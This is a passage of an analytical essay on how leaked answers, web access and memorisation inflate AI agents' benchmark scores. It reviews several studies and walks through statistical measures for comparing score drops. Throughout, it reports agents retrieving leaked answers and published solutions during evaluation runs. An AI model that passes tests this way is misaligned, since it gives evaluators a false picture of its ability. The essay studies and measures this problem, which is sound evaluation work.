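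The table gives the agent's scores with search off and on, and the number of questions for which it retrieved a leaked answer. The last column gives the share of all questions for which the agent retrieved a leaked answer and answered correctly. The detected leaks added at most this much to the score, and they added the full amount only if the agent would have got all of these questions wrong without them.

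| Benchmark | Questions | Search off | Search on | Leaked answers | Most they could add (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 | 2.6 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 | 7.5 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 | 23.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 | 0.7 |
| HLE (149 biology and chemistry questions) | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 | 2.0 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 | 2.7 |

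On MedXpertQA, search added 12.2 points, and the detected leaks could explain at most 0.7 of them. Unless the detector missed many leaks, nearly all of the gain came from ordinary searching. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance-exam questions, the leaks could in principle explain the entire gain of 14.9 points.

The leaks probably explain much less. With search on, the agent answered about 85% of MedMCQA's other questions correctly. If it would have done equally well on the 507 leaked questions without the leaks, the leaks added about 2.5 points. If it would have scored only 72.5% on them, its average with search off, the leaks added about 5.5 points. Both estimates assume that the leaked questions are of average difficulty, which can't be confirmed from the published totals.

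The study's headline claim is that leaks inflate performance by up to 4%. This appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 HLE questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions where no search result looked related to a benchmark (20.8%). But the agent retrieved leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, so detected answers can account for at most 2 points. The rule for flagging search results was also very broad, matching any GitHub address, for example, and addresses containing words such as "quiz" or "test". With so few questions, chance could easily produce the remaining difference.

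The step-by-step records give better evidence that the agent used the answers it found. On MedMCQA, its current answer was correct 19% of the time at the step where it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time at the next step. The size of this jump is somewhat misleading because the study counted steps with no answer yet as wrong. Some websites also listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, so the agent could pick the wrong option at first and correct itself a step or two later.

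The study ran three commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions. For 60 of them, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. It missed only three questions without search, so removing search can have made it fail at most three of those 60. Step Deep Research visited such pages for 9 questions, and its score fell from 93% to 92% without search.

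All these comparisons either turn search off entirely or divide one run into groups. Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, but this study didn't do that with the leaking pages, so it measures exposure much better than it measures the effect on scores.

### When the evidence looks like a leak

To block leaks across the whole web, an evaluator can filter pages by their content. Han and colleagues recommend checking retrieved pages for the exact text of test questions. A filter could run this check before a page reaches the model and withhold any match. This would catch copies at addresses missing from a blocklist, although a paraphrase, a translation or a photograph of an exam paper could get through.

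The filter could also remove legitimate evidence. The third commercial agent, Valyu, searches curated sources that include PubMed, a database of medical papers. It retrieved no leaked answers on the MedQA questions. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts, the study found leaks in 65 according to its appendix but 78% according to its main text.

Either way, the agent was mostly finding the papers the questions were based on. That is a leak if the benchmark is meant to test reasoning from general medical knowledge, but not if it is meant to test whether an agent can find the study that answers a question.

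In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested the effect of removing source papers from Munin, a research assistant that answers from a research group's own library of papers. They asked it 50 questions, each based on a single paper, first with the full library and then with a copy that lacked the 49 source papers and the 2,247 text passages taken from them. They also disabled outside network access so that Munin couldn't find the missing papers on the web.

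Before each run, the team checked that every source paper was in the full library and absent from the reduced one. The removal had failed earlier in the work because the team had added a separate index of passages that the old procedure didn't clear.

Running on either of two Qwen models, Munin declined to answer about nine in ten of the questions it had got right before the papers were removed. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it declined about eight in ten. Most of those correct answers therefore depended on retrieval, but Munin had found them by reading the relevant paper, as its designers intended, and not by exploiting a leak. Removing source documents from a search benchmark would cause a similarly severe drop, and an evaluator would be wrong to subtract it from the score as contamination.

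### Giving every agent the same collection

The web changes between runs, and search companies can change how they rank pages without notice. An open run in March and a filtered run in June may therefore produce different scores for reasons unrelated to the filter. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, avoids this by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are deliberately hard to find. To build the document collection, the researchers gave o3 each question with its answer and had it search for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages were sufficient and looking for more where they weren't. The researchers kept 830 questions. They also added pages that looked relevant but didn't help, which they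 found by splitting each question into simpler searches. Each question has on average about 6 useful documents and 76 distracting ones.

A fixed collection can still contain leaks, but it is finite, so an evaluator can search every document for the text of the questions and delete any copies. Every agent also searches the same documents. The 830 questions may be easier than the ones the team dropped, because the team kept only those for which o3 or the students could find sufficient evidence.

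Because the document collection stays the same, the evaluator can also change only the search tool. BM25, the simpler of two tools, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a language model to compare the meaning of each document with that of the query.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
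| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

With the same documents, the better search tool added 14 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled the scores of GPT-4.1 and Opus 4. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the useful documents for each question directly, it answered 93.5% correctly. So most of its failures in the ordinary runs happened because it didn't find the evidence, and a run with no search would have revealed almost none of this.

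### Why live access can lower a score

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search, 4 points above its score on the fixed collection with BM25 and 10 points below its score there with the better search tool. The live score could therefore suggest that web access helped or hurt the agent, depending on which tool the offline run used, but neither gap measures the effect of leaked answers.

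Unlike stored copies, live pages can also block automated visitors or change after somebody writes the question. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *UniACE* that changes in page availability or search results can look like a model's failure when the agent couldn't reach the evidence. Their framework runs several agent benchmarks in a common harness and can replace live access with fixed snapshots of the web content. In matched online and offline runs, scores depended substantially on which evidence the agent could reach and how its tools presented it. Zhu and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

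The way documents are presented can change an agent's score even when the documents are the same. The agents in BrowseComp-Plus normally saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open full documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. A snapshot that strips out menus and advertising might also raise scores, because the useful text would appear sooner.

Retrieved documents can even lower a model's score. Fischer and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B 199 questions about biology papers. It answered 38.7% correctly from memory, but only 21.1% when its prompt included the top five documents from a single search. With the documents, it declined to answer half of the questions, up from 4%, but it was about as accurate on the ones it attempted.

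With the same model, the full Munin system, which can search repeatedly and read whole papers, scored 87.4% with web access and 66.3% without it. Its local library contained the source paper for all 199 questions, so the 21-point drop didn't come from removing those papers. The web may have supplied better copies of the papers or supporting evidence, or it may have supplied leaked answers, since the questions come from a public benchmark. Rerunning the system with web access but blocking pages that contain the questions would help separate these explanations.

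Opposing effects can also offset each other. If leaked answers raise an agent's live score by 5 points and unreachable pages lower it by 7, the agent will score 2 points higher on a clean, complete snapshot, even though leaks inflated its live score. To measure the effect of the leaks, the evaluator should use the same search tool and the same pages in both runs, except for the pages that leak answers, which should be removed from one run.

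## Closed-book runs and the problem of memory

An agent that passes a task without network access may still have recalled the solution from training. If it recalls the solution in both the open and the sealed run, comparing the two runs does not show where the solution came from.

Cutting the network therefore limits only retrieval during the run. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks in the open run and 70 in the sealed one, and that in 20 of those 70 it recalled a fix it couldn't have derived. The 10-point drop is a fair estimate of how much network access helped on these tasks. But on similar bugs that nobody has fixed yet, the agent would fix only about 50 in 100.

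A closed-book run removes every form of retrieval and leaves the model with the task, its computing tools and what it learned in training. An evaluator can find out how much of the score comes from memory by questioning the model about the solutions, or by choosing tasks whose solutions appeared after the model's training ended.

### Probing models for SWE-bench Verified solutions

OpenAI took the questioning approach, using GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the identifier, description, fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to elicit the other model's knowledge of the task. It could change its approach between turns and could also write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained. GPT-5 might have given away the answer, so a second judge checked the strongest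 cases for leaks.

Given part of one sentence from a Django task, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the maintainers had added. The condition also covered a missing password, which the hint hadn't mentioned.

The published example for Opus 4.5 is less convincing. Opus recited a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the code beneath it. But the fix deleted those lines, so they had already appeared in public versions of Astropy, and any agent attempting the task can read them in the file. Reciting them suggests that Opus had seen the project, but is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

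OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to pass problems they have seen in training, but it doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect of memory from an offline score. OpenAI's probing also shows what a model can produce when pressed, which may differ from what it uses while fixing a bug.

OpenAI used the same method on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Memory is therefore probably a smaller problem for offline scores on that benchmark, such as the 73.0% Cursor measured for Opus 4.8, although OpenAI didn't probe Opus 4.8 itself.

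### Mathematics problems with dated solutions

Choosing tasks by date avoids the need to probe a model for memorised answers. Research mathematics suits this approach because the solution to a problem becomes public on a particular date, and before then there should have been nothing to memorise.

A problem that everybody believes to be open may have an old solution. Many examples come from the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős Problem 397, one of those credited to AI, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model that proves such a result may have worked it out or may have seen it before. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a review of 700 conjectures labelled open in the Erdős database. The reviewers classified 13 as addressed,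 but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. It is also hard to show that no earlier solution exists. For Problem 728, a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions found none, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that there may still be one.

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a benchmark from such problems and ran agents on it under three levels of access. Of its 200 problems, 90 were still open, and the earliest solutions the researchers found for the other 110 dated from 2026. They tested seven models on 50 of the problems, 40 solved and 10 open.

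The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For a yes-or-no question, the agent had to give the answer and prove it, so a correct guess alone got no credit. Two independent checkers had to accept the proof. Requiring a formal proof also makes the test harder to pass from memory, because a model might have memorized that a conjecture is false and still be unable to write the proof.

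### Closed-book, frozen literature and live web

Each attempt took place in a fresh container with Lean, its mathematics library and Python. No command in the container could use the network. In the two conditions that allowed retrieval, the harness searched and fetched pages outside the container and logged every request. The three conditions were:

- closed-book, with no retrieval, which Yao and colleagues treat as the main condition;
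- frozen literature, with search limited to what four sources (arXiv, Wikipedia, OpenAlex and MathOverflow) had published before 6 January 2026, about a week before the earliest solution;
- live web, with no date limit.

The frozen condition is there because mathematicians normally work with the literature. An agent that scores higher with web access may have found a useful lemma from 1987 or the finished proof, and comparing closed-book and live-web runs doesn't show which. The frozen collection should contain the lemma but not the proof.

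This collection needed care to build because search engines index the current text of a page. A Wikipedia article that existed in 2025 may since have been updated with news that the problem is solved. So the harness returned the last version from before the cutoff and checked each search result against that version. It showed only journal and conference records from OpenAlex, an index of scholarly papers, because a record that merges several versions of a preprint can contain a newer abstract.

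The researchers also removed clues from the problem files. They replaced names with neutral codes, turned titles that stated a result into questions, and deleted remarks that hinted at the solution. Such clues can help a model recall a solution as well as search for one. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had reproduced a SWE-bench fix from little more than the task's identifier.

Each model had one attempt per problem in each condition, with a three-hour limit. Yao and colleagues ran the whole experiment under two protocols. In the native protocol, the attempt ended when the agent stopped. In the continuation protocol, the harness resumed the session each time the agent stopped and showed it how much time remained. The attempt ended when the proof passed a preliminary check, the time ran out or the agent stalled.

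### Excluding problems a model may have seen

Yao and colleagues report each score on all 40 solved problems and again on a "clean" subset, which differs between models. They first remove every problem with a solution dated on or before the model's training cutoff. The cutoff is 30 June 2026 for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. For the open-weight models they use the release date, which is cautious because training data must end some time before release. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came out on 10 September, so it has only five clean problems.

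They also remove problems whose key mathematics came from a model in the same family. AI systems produced the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 solutions, including 21 where it came from OpenAI's models. In these cases, the publication date doesn't reliably show whether a model could have trained on the proof, because a developer has its own model's proof before anyone else does and could use it in later stages of training.

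The family rule can make a clean score understate what a model can derive. If an earlier OpenAI model found a proof by reasoning, a newer one may be able to do the same, but the rule discards the problems that the family is known to be able to solve.

GPT-6.1-sol's closed-book results don't show an obvious memory effect. In the continuation protocol it solved 4 of its 15 clean problems (27%) and 3 of the 25 excluded ones (12%). If it had been reproducing proofs from its training data, it should have done better on the excluded ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the counts are small and the clean subset includes the three easiest problems.

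### What the agents solved

The table gives the results of the continuation protocol. The last column lists the clean solves for closed-book, frozen literature and live web, in that order.

| Model | Closed-book (of 40) | Frozen literature (of 40) | Live web (of 40) | Clean problems | Clean solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 3 / 3 / 18 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 | 15 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
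| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 | 15 | 2 / 0 / 6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 33 | 3 / 2 / 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 16 | 0 / 2 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 19 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Total | 19 | 15 | 112 | | |

The native protocol produced 9 solves closed-book, 10 with the frozen literature and 69 with the live web. Across all 14 runs (seven models under two protocols), the totals were 28, 25 and 181, out of 560 attempts in each condition.

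Adding the frozen literature made no measurable difference. It produced more solves than closed-book in two runs, fewer in four and the same number in eight. (The paper's text gives three runs with fewer, but its table shows four.) The models had presumably learned much of this literature in training, so access to it may have added little.

However, the experiment was unlikely to detect a small benefit. The 53 closed-book and frozen solves came from only eight problems, and 44 of them came from three problems that people had solved with short constructions. The agents succeeded in about half of their attempts on those three problems, but in only 9 of 1,036 attempts on the other 37. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on three fairly easy problems, for which an agent may not need the literature.

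Moving from the frozen literature to the live web added 156 solves. The live web gave agents access to the published solutions, but also to other recent papers and every site outside the four frozen sources, such as code repositories and lecture notes. To help separate these, Yao and colleagues searched each agent's request logs for the known addresses of the solution and found a match in 167 of the 181 live-web solves. In the other 14, the agent may have solved the problem itself or found a copy at an unlisted address.

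Like the coding agents, some of these agents probably fetched solutions that they could have worked out. The agents had 28 solves with no retrieval, but only 14 of their live-web solves came from attempts with no recorded fetch of a solution. Unnecessary fetches can't account for more than a small part of the 167 fetched solutions, though, so most of the live-web solves depended on access to newer material.

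The ten open problems are a further check. No closed-book or frozen attempt produced an accepted proof of any of them, but three live-web attempts did, before any manual review. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem without a published solution.

### Erdős Problem 152

A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum. In the set {1, 2, 5}, for example, the sums (counting each number added to itself) are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10. The 10 is isolated because neither 9 nor 11 is a sum. Erdős Problem 152 asks whether the number of isolated sums must grow without limit as Sidon sets get larger. The answer is yes, according to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 152*, an entry in a library of formally stated conjectures. The entry credits the proof to the company's own prover agent.

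The Lean proof has been public since 3 April 2026. In the *OpenFrontiers* runs, agents solved the problem in 11 of the 14 attempts with the live web and in none of the 28 without it. In each of those 11, the agent had first fetched the problem's web page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

The proof was public almost three months before the training cutoff of the Claude and GPT models, so they could have seen it, and the date rule excludes the problem from every model's clean subset. Yet none of them reproduced it closed-book. A solution that was available before the cutoff may be missing from the training data, or the model may not have retained enough of it to rebuild a long formal proof. Excluding problems by date is a sensible precaution, but the model doesn't necessarily remember the excluded problems.

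The 28 failures don't prove that the problem is beyond these models either, since three hours and one attempt may not have been enough. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Problem 152 was among the harder ones that DeepMind's agents solved, but even the simplest agent solved it with a large enough budget.

### When agents give up early

Under the native protocol, many agents used almost none of their three hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5's median closed-book attempt lasted 0.3 minutes, and it submitted a Lean file in only 3 of 50 attempts. Its score of zero therefore mainly reflects how briefly it tried. When the harness kept resuming the session, Claude solved four problems, and GPT-6.1-sol solved seven, up from two. Even then, 41 of Claude's 50 closed-book attempts stalled, with the agent repeating that it could make no progress.

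Persistence also changed how much the agents gained from the web. Claude solved 6 problems with live access under the native protocol and 24 under continuation. Finding a published proof and adapting it to the task's exact statement and version of Lean evidently take some persistence. An evaluator who used only the native protocol would have found that web access let Claude solve 6 more problems, compared with 20 more under continuation.

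Differences of one or two solves mean little with a single attempt per problem. For example, GLM-5.3 solved two problems closed-book under the native protocol and none under continuation, although continuation can only give an agent more time.

### Search questions too recent to remember

Memory is a bigger problem for search benchmarks, because the answer is often a single name or date. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, first measured how many questions from existing benchmarks models could answer without tools. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. The average across six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%. Counting the best of four attempts makes these figures higher than single-attempt scores would be, and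 the prompt encouraged guessing.

The researchers then let the agents search the fixed document collection of BrowseComp-Plus after removing every document that supported the answer. All six models did worse than with no search. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and the average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

According to the paper, scores fell because agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and unhelpful results draw them away from correct ones. In the transcripts, more than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. But the prompts also differed. The closed-book prompt included an instruction to make a best guess when uncertain, while the search prompt required a rigorous investigation with cross-checked sources. Some of the fall may come from agents that suspected the right answer but rejected it for lack of evidence.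 In either case, a re-run that removes the evidence but keeps the search tool can understate what a model can answer from memory.

To take memory out of the test, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They drew these facts from regularly updated sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities, and left out widely reported events. Reviewers rejected a question if they could find older pages that would replace all the recent evidence.

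Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions, which is good evidence that the models could not answer them from memory. The paper says that with search, the models scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than they did on BrowseComp. Its table shows a wider range of drops for the 11 models, from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with nine of them falling by more than 25.

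### Does lost memory explain the gap?

The researchers attribute the gap to lost memory rather than harder questions. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* repeats this as an established result. The main evidence is a test in which people attempted questions from both benchmarks using only web search. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about the same time on both sets.

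The agents' scores fit this explanation to some extent. They scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp, far above the human searchers, but between 28% and 43% on the new questions, much closer to the humans' scores. They also answered many BrowseComp questions after very few searches, as they would if they could already guess the answer, but did so much less often on the new questions.

But the paper doesn't report how many questions the people attempted. If they attempted 100 from each benchmark, the true difference in difficulty could still be about 13 points in either direction. Questions that are equally hard for people may also not be equally hard for agents. All the agents used one search service, which the researchers list as a limitation. That service may cover obscure pages from the past few weeks less well than older pages.

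The size of the drops doesn't follow the models' closed-book scores very closely. The table compares them for the six models with both figures.

| Model | Closed-book, best of four | Drop from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 32.4 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 30.7 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 34.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 23.1 points |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 30.5 points |
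| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 30.1 points |

MiniMax answered almost twice as many questions from memory as GLM 5.1, but its score dropped slightly less. For every model except MiniMax, the drop is larger than the share of questions it could answer from memory, even with four attempts. Recalled answers alone therefore can't account for most of these drops. Partial memory, which the closed-book test doesn't measure, might explain the rest, since a model that can't name the answer may still recall which people or places to search for.

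Leaked answers are another possible cause. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark of fresh questions, cites a report by Anthropic that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. Agents that used live web search to answer BrowseComp questions could have found some of those answers during the run, whereas answers to the new questions had not had time to leak. Part of the gap may therefore arise because agents could no longer retrieve leaked answers, which is the effect a restricted re-run measures.

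A more direct test would use only the BrowseComp questions that a model fails in many closed-book attempts. The evaluator would run the model on these with search, but block pages that contain the benchmark's answers. If the score fell to about the model's LiveBrowseComp score, recalled and leaked answers would explain most of the gap. If it stayed well above that, the rest of the gap would have to come from partial memory or from LiveBrowseComp's questions being harder.

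## Comparing drops between models of different strength

Restricted re-runs often cover several models. Comparing how far their scores fell, either in points or as a share of the open score, can mislead readers about which model relied most on retrieval, because a drop depends on how many tasks the model can solve offline as well as on how well it retrieves answers.

Suppose a model can solve a share s of the tasks offline and retrieves the answers to a share r of the rest. Its open score is s + (1 − s)r. Running the model offline removes the second term, so the point drop is (1 − s)r. A weak model solves fewer tasks offline, so it loses more points than a strong model with the same r. The relative drop, which divides the point drop by the open score, exaggerates this difference because the weak model's open score is also lower.

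The table applies this to two invented models that each retrieve 30% of the answers they can't work out.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline score (s) | 10% | 70% |
| Open score | 37% | 79% |
| Point drop | 27 | 9 |
| Relative drop | 73% | 11% |
| Recovered share | 30% | 30% |

Most of the weak model's passes came from retrieval, so its score depends far more on it. That does not mean the weak model is better at retrieving answers or does it more readily. Dividing the point drop by the offline failure rate, 1 − s, gives the recovered share r, which is the share of offline failures that access turned into passes.

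### The same problem in medicine

Medical statisticians face this problem when they apply the result of a drug trial to patients with a different baseline risk. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, credits the solution to Sheps, a biostatistician who published it in 1958. She argued that if a treatment raises the risk of an outcome, one should compare the proportions of treated and untreated people who avoid that outcome.

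*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of penicillin, which can cause a severe allergic reaction. The drug can't add a reaction in a patient who would have had one anyway, so it can only affect patients who wouldn't. For an agent, access corresponds to the drug and a pass to the reaction. Sheps's ratio is then the open failure rate divided by the restricted failure rate, and the recovered share is one minus that ratio.

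Huitfeldt and colleagues show that the ratio stays the same across groups with different baseline risks if the treatment never prevents the outcome, and if susceptibility to the treatment is equally common in each group and unrelated to the baseline risk. For agents, the conditions are that access never makes a model fail a task it would otherwise solve, and that answers are as easy to retrieve for tasks the model can't solve as for tasks it can, but neither condition is certain to hold.

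### Four scales for one pair of models

Cursor's runs of Opus 4.8 (at max effort) and Composer 2.5 on SWE-Bench Pro show how much the choice of scale matters. Opus fell from 87.1% to 73.0% without access, and Composer fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

| Scale | Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point drop | 14.1 | 20.7 | How many points of the score depended on access? |
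| Relative drop | 16% | 28% | What share of the open score depended on access? |
| Recovered share | 52% | 45% | What share of offline failures did access turn into passes? |
| Change in log-odds | 0.92 | 0.92 | By what factor did access multiply the odds of passing? |

The odds of passing are the pass rate divided by the failure rate. Opus passed about 6.8 tasks for each one it failed with access, and about 2.7 without. Composer's odds fell from about 3.0 to 1.2. Access multiplied both models' odds by about 2.5, which raised their log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by about 0.92. Statisticians often use log-odds because they treat passes and failures symmetrically and never imply a score above 100%. But a change in log-odds doesn't correspond to any count of tasks, and it doesn't recover r in the simple model. The change is 1.67 for one of the invented models and 0.48 for the other,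 although they retrieve equally well.

Two of the measures show Composer depending more on access, a third shows Opus gaining more, and the fourth shows the two as equal. These results are compatible because the measures capture different things. Correcting a leaderboard requires the point drop, while comparing how effectively the models used the available answers requires the recovered share.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives matching formulas for any cause and effect. In its terms, the relative drop is the probability that the model would have failed a task without access, given that it passed with access. The recovered share is the probability that the model would have passed a task with access, given that it failed without it. Both readings assume that access never makes the model fail a task it would otherwise solve, and that the two conditions differ only in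 access.

The scales can also be compared by using Composer's result on each to predict Opus's open score from Opus's restricted score of 73.0%. Composer's point drop predicts 93.7%, and its relative drop predicts an impossible 101%. Its recovered share predicts 85.2% and its change in log-odds predicts 87.2%, both close to the actual 87.1%. One pair of models can't establish which of these last two scales carries over better between models.

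### What a fall from two solves to none establishes

The mathematics problems in OpenFrontiers are an extreme case because the agents solved so few of the 40 problems closed-book. The table uses the closed-book and live-web runs under the continuation protocol, in which the harness resumed agents that stopped early. The last column gives the recovered share under the native protocol, in which the harness did not resume them.

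| Model | Live web | Closed-book | Relative drop | Recovered share | Recovered share, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 27 | 7 | 74% | 61% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 4 | 83% | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16 | 2 | 88% | 37% | 10% |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 3 | 80% | 32% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15 | 3 | 80% | 32% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13 | 0 | 100% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2 | 0 | 100% | 5% | 3% |

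GPT-6.1-sol made the most use of the web but has the smallest relative drop, while Qwen has the largest possible relative drop despite making almost no use of the web. Ranking the models by relative drop would put Qwen level with GLM-5.3, which gained 13 solves from web access.

Qwen's 100% drop is also based on only two solves, for which McNemar's test gives p = 0.5. For GPT-6.1-sol, the test gives p below 0.001 even in the least favourable case, where the model failed with the live web on all seven tasks it solved closed-book.

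Qwen's recovered share is much more certain than its relative drop. The share is 2 successes out of the 40 problems Qwen failed closed-book, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 17%. A true rate of 30% is very unlikely, because Qwen would then have solved about 12 of them. The two successes indicate that Qwen rarely used the web successfully, but they don't show whether its few passes depended on the web.

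The recovered share has a small denominator for strong models, because they fail few tasks. Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 with the network sealed. If it solved two of those four with open access, the recovered share would be 50%, and if it solved three, 75%. The point drop is more informative for such a strong model because it can be at most 0.6 points.

### Testing whether two drops differ

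An evaluator can compare two models' drops with the bootstrap, a method that resamples the tasks. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, a program draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates both drops and the difference between them. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form an approximate confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the models' drops.

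The program should keep each task's four outcomes together, one for each model with and without access. Two models often lose the same tasks, such as those whose tests only the published fix can pass. These shared losses cancel in the difference, which makes the interval narrower. If the evaluator repeated the runs, the program can first average each outcome over the repeats, as Liu and Han did when they compared harnesses.

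*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) used paired resampling to compare eight models' forecasting scores across four retrieval settings, on the 233 questions that every model had answered in all four. All eight models scored higher with filtered online search than with an archive, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only for GPT-6 Sol. The agreement among the models was therefore better evidence of a difference than most of the individual results.

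However, resampling can't give a reliable interval when counts are very small. Qwen has no closed-book solves, so every resample has none either. The relative drop is then 100% in every resample where it can be calculated, which gives an interval from 100% to 100%. An exact method for small counts avoids this false certainty.

Coding agents are a more typical case. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, four from each of the benchmark's 11 public projects. The original containers still held the fix in their history, and the restricted runs followed the design of Cursor's strict harness. Each model attempted each task once at each effort setting. The table shows the results at the highest setting tested, in order of restricted score.

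| Model | Open score | Restricted score | Lost solves | Gained solves | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.1% | 72.7% | 6 | 1 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.2% | 70.5% | 11 | 1 | 77% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 72.7% | 61.4% | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 77.3% | 59.1% | 8 | 0 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 84.1% | 56.8% | 13 | 1 | 63% |
| Inkling | 65.9% | 54.5% | 5 | 0 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | 50.0% | 13 | 0 | 59% |
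| GLM-5.2 | 70.5% | 43.2% | 13 | 1 | 48% |

All eight models scored lower without access, and the drop was statistically significant for five of them. This doesn't establish that those five drops differ from the other three. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 29.5 points (p < 0.001) and GPT-5.6-terra lost 11.4 (p = 0.18), a difference of 18.2 points. The 95% interval for that difference depends on how many of the same tasks both models lost. It would run from just below zero to about 37 points if the lost solves overlapped only by chance, and from about 7 to 30 if Sonnet also lost every task that terra lost. The published totals don't include the overlap, so even the largest drop in the study may not differ reliably from one of the smallest.

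Cursor's larger benchmark supports a firmer comparison of Opus 4.8 and Composer. These estimates assume that each score comes from one attempt at each of the 731 tasks, that each model also gained 15 solves in the restricted run, and that the models' losses overlapped only by chance. Composer's score fell 6.6 points more than Opus's (95% interval about 2 to 11). Opus's recovered share was 7 percentage points higher than Composer's (95% interval about −3 to 17). It is therefore fairly likely that Composer's score depended more on access, but there is little evidence that Opus was better at using it.

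### Do stronger models retrieve more?

Recovered shares seem to strongly support Jain's claim that newer models copy more, at least for Claude. On SWE-bench Multilingual at max effort, the share rises from 1% for Opus 4.6 to 22% for Opus 4.7 and 51% for Opus 4.8. With 300 tasks, chance could easily shift each figure by about ten percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Offline ability changed much less over those three versions, from 76.1% to 82.0%. That six-point gain alone seems unlikely to explain why the recovered share rose from almost nothing to a half. The share doesn't rise among the GPT models. At the xhigh setting, it is 15% for GPT-5.4 and 13% for GPT-5.5. Composer had the lowest restricted score in Jain's table, but its share is 27%, higher than Opus 4.7's.

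Sun and colleagues' results show no clear relationship between offline strength and recovered share. The two models with the best restricted scores have recovered shares of 42% and 77%, and the two with the worst have 59% and 48%. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, luna scored lowest on Terminal-Bench at the same effort setting but has the highest recovered share on SWE-Bench Pro. A comparison based on 44 tasks could easily miss a moderate relationship in either direction.

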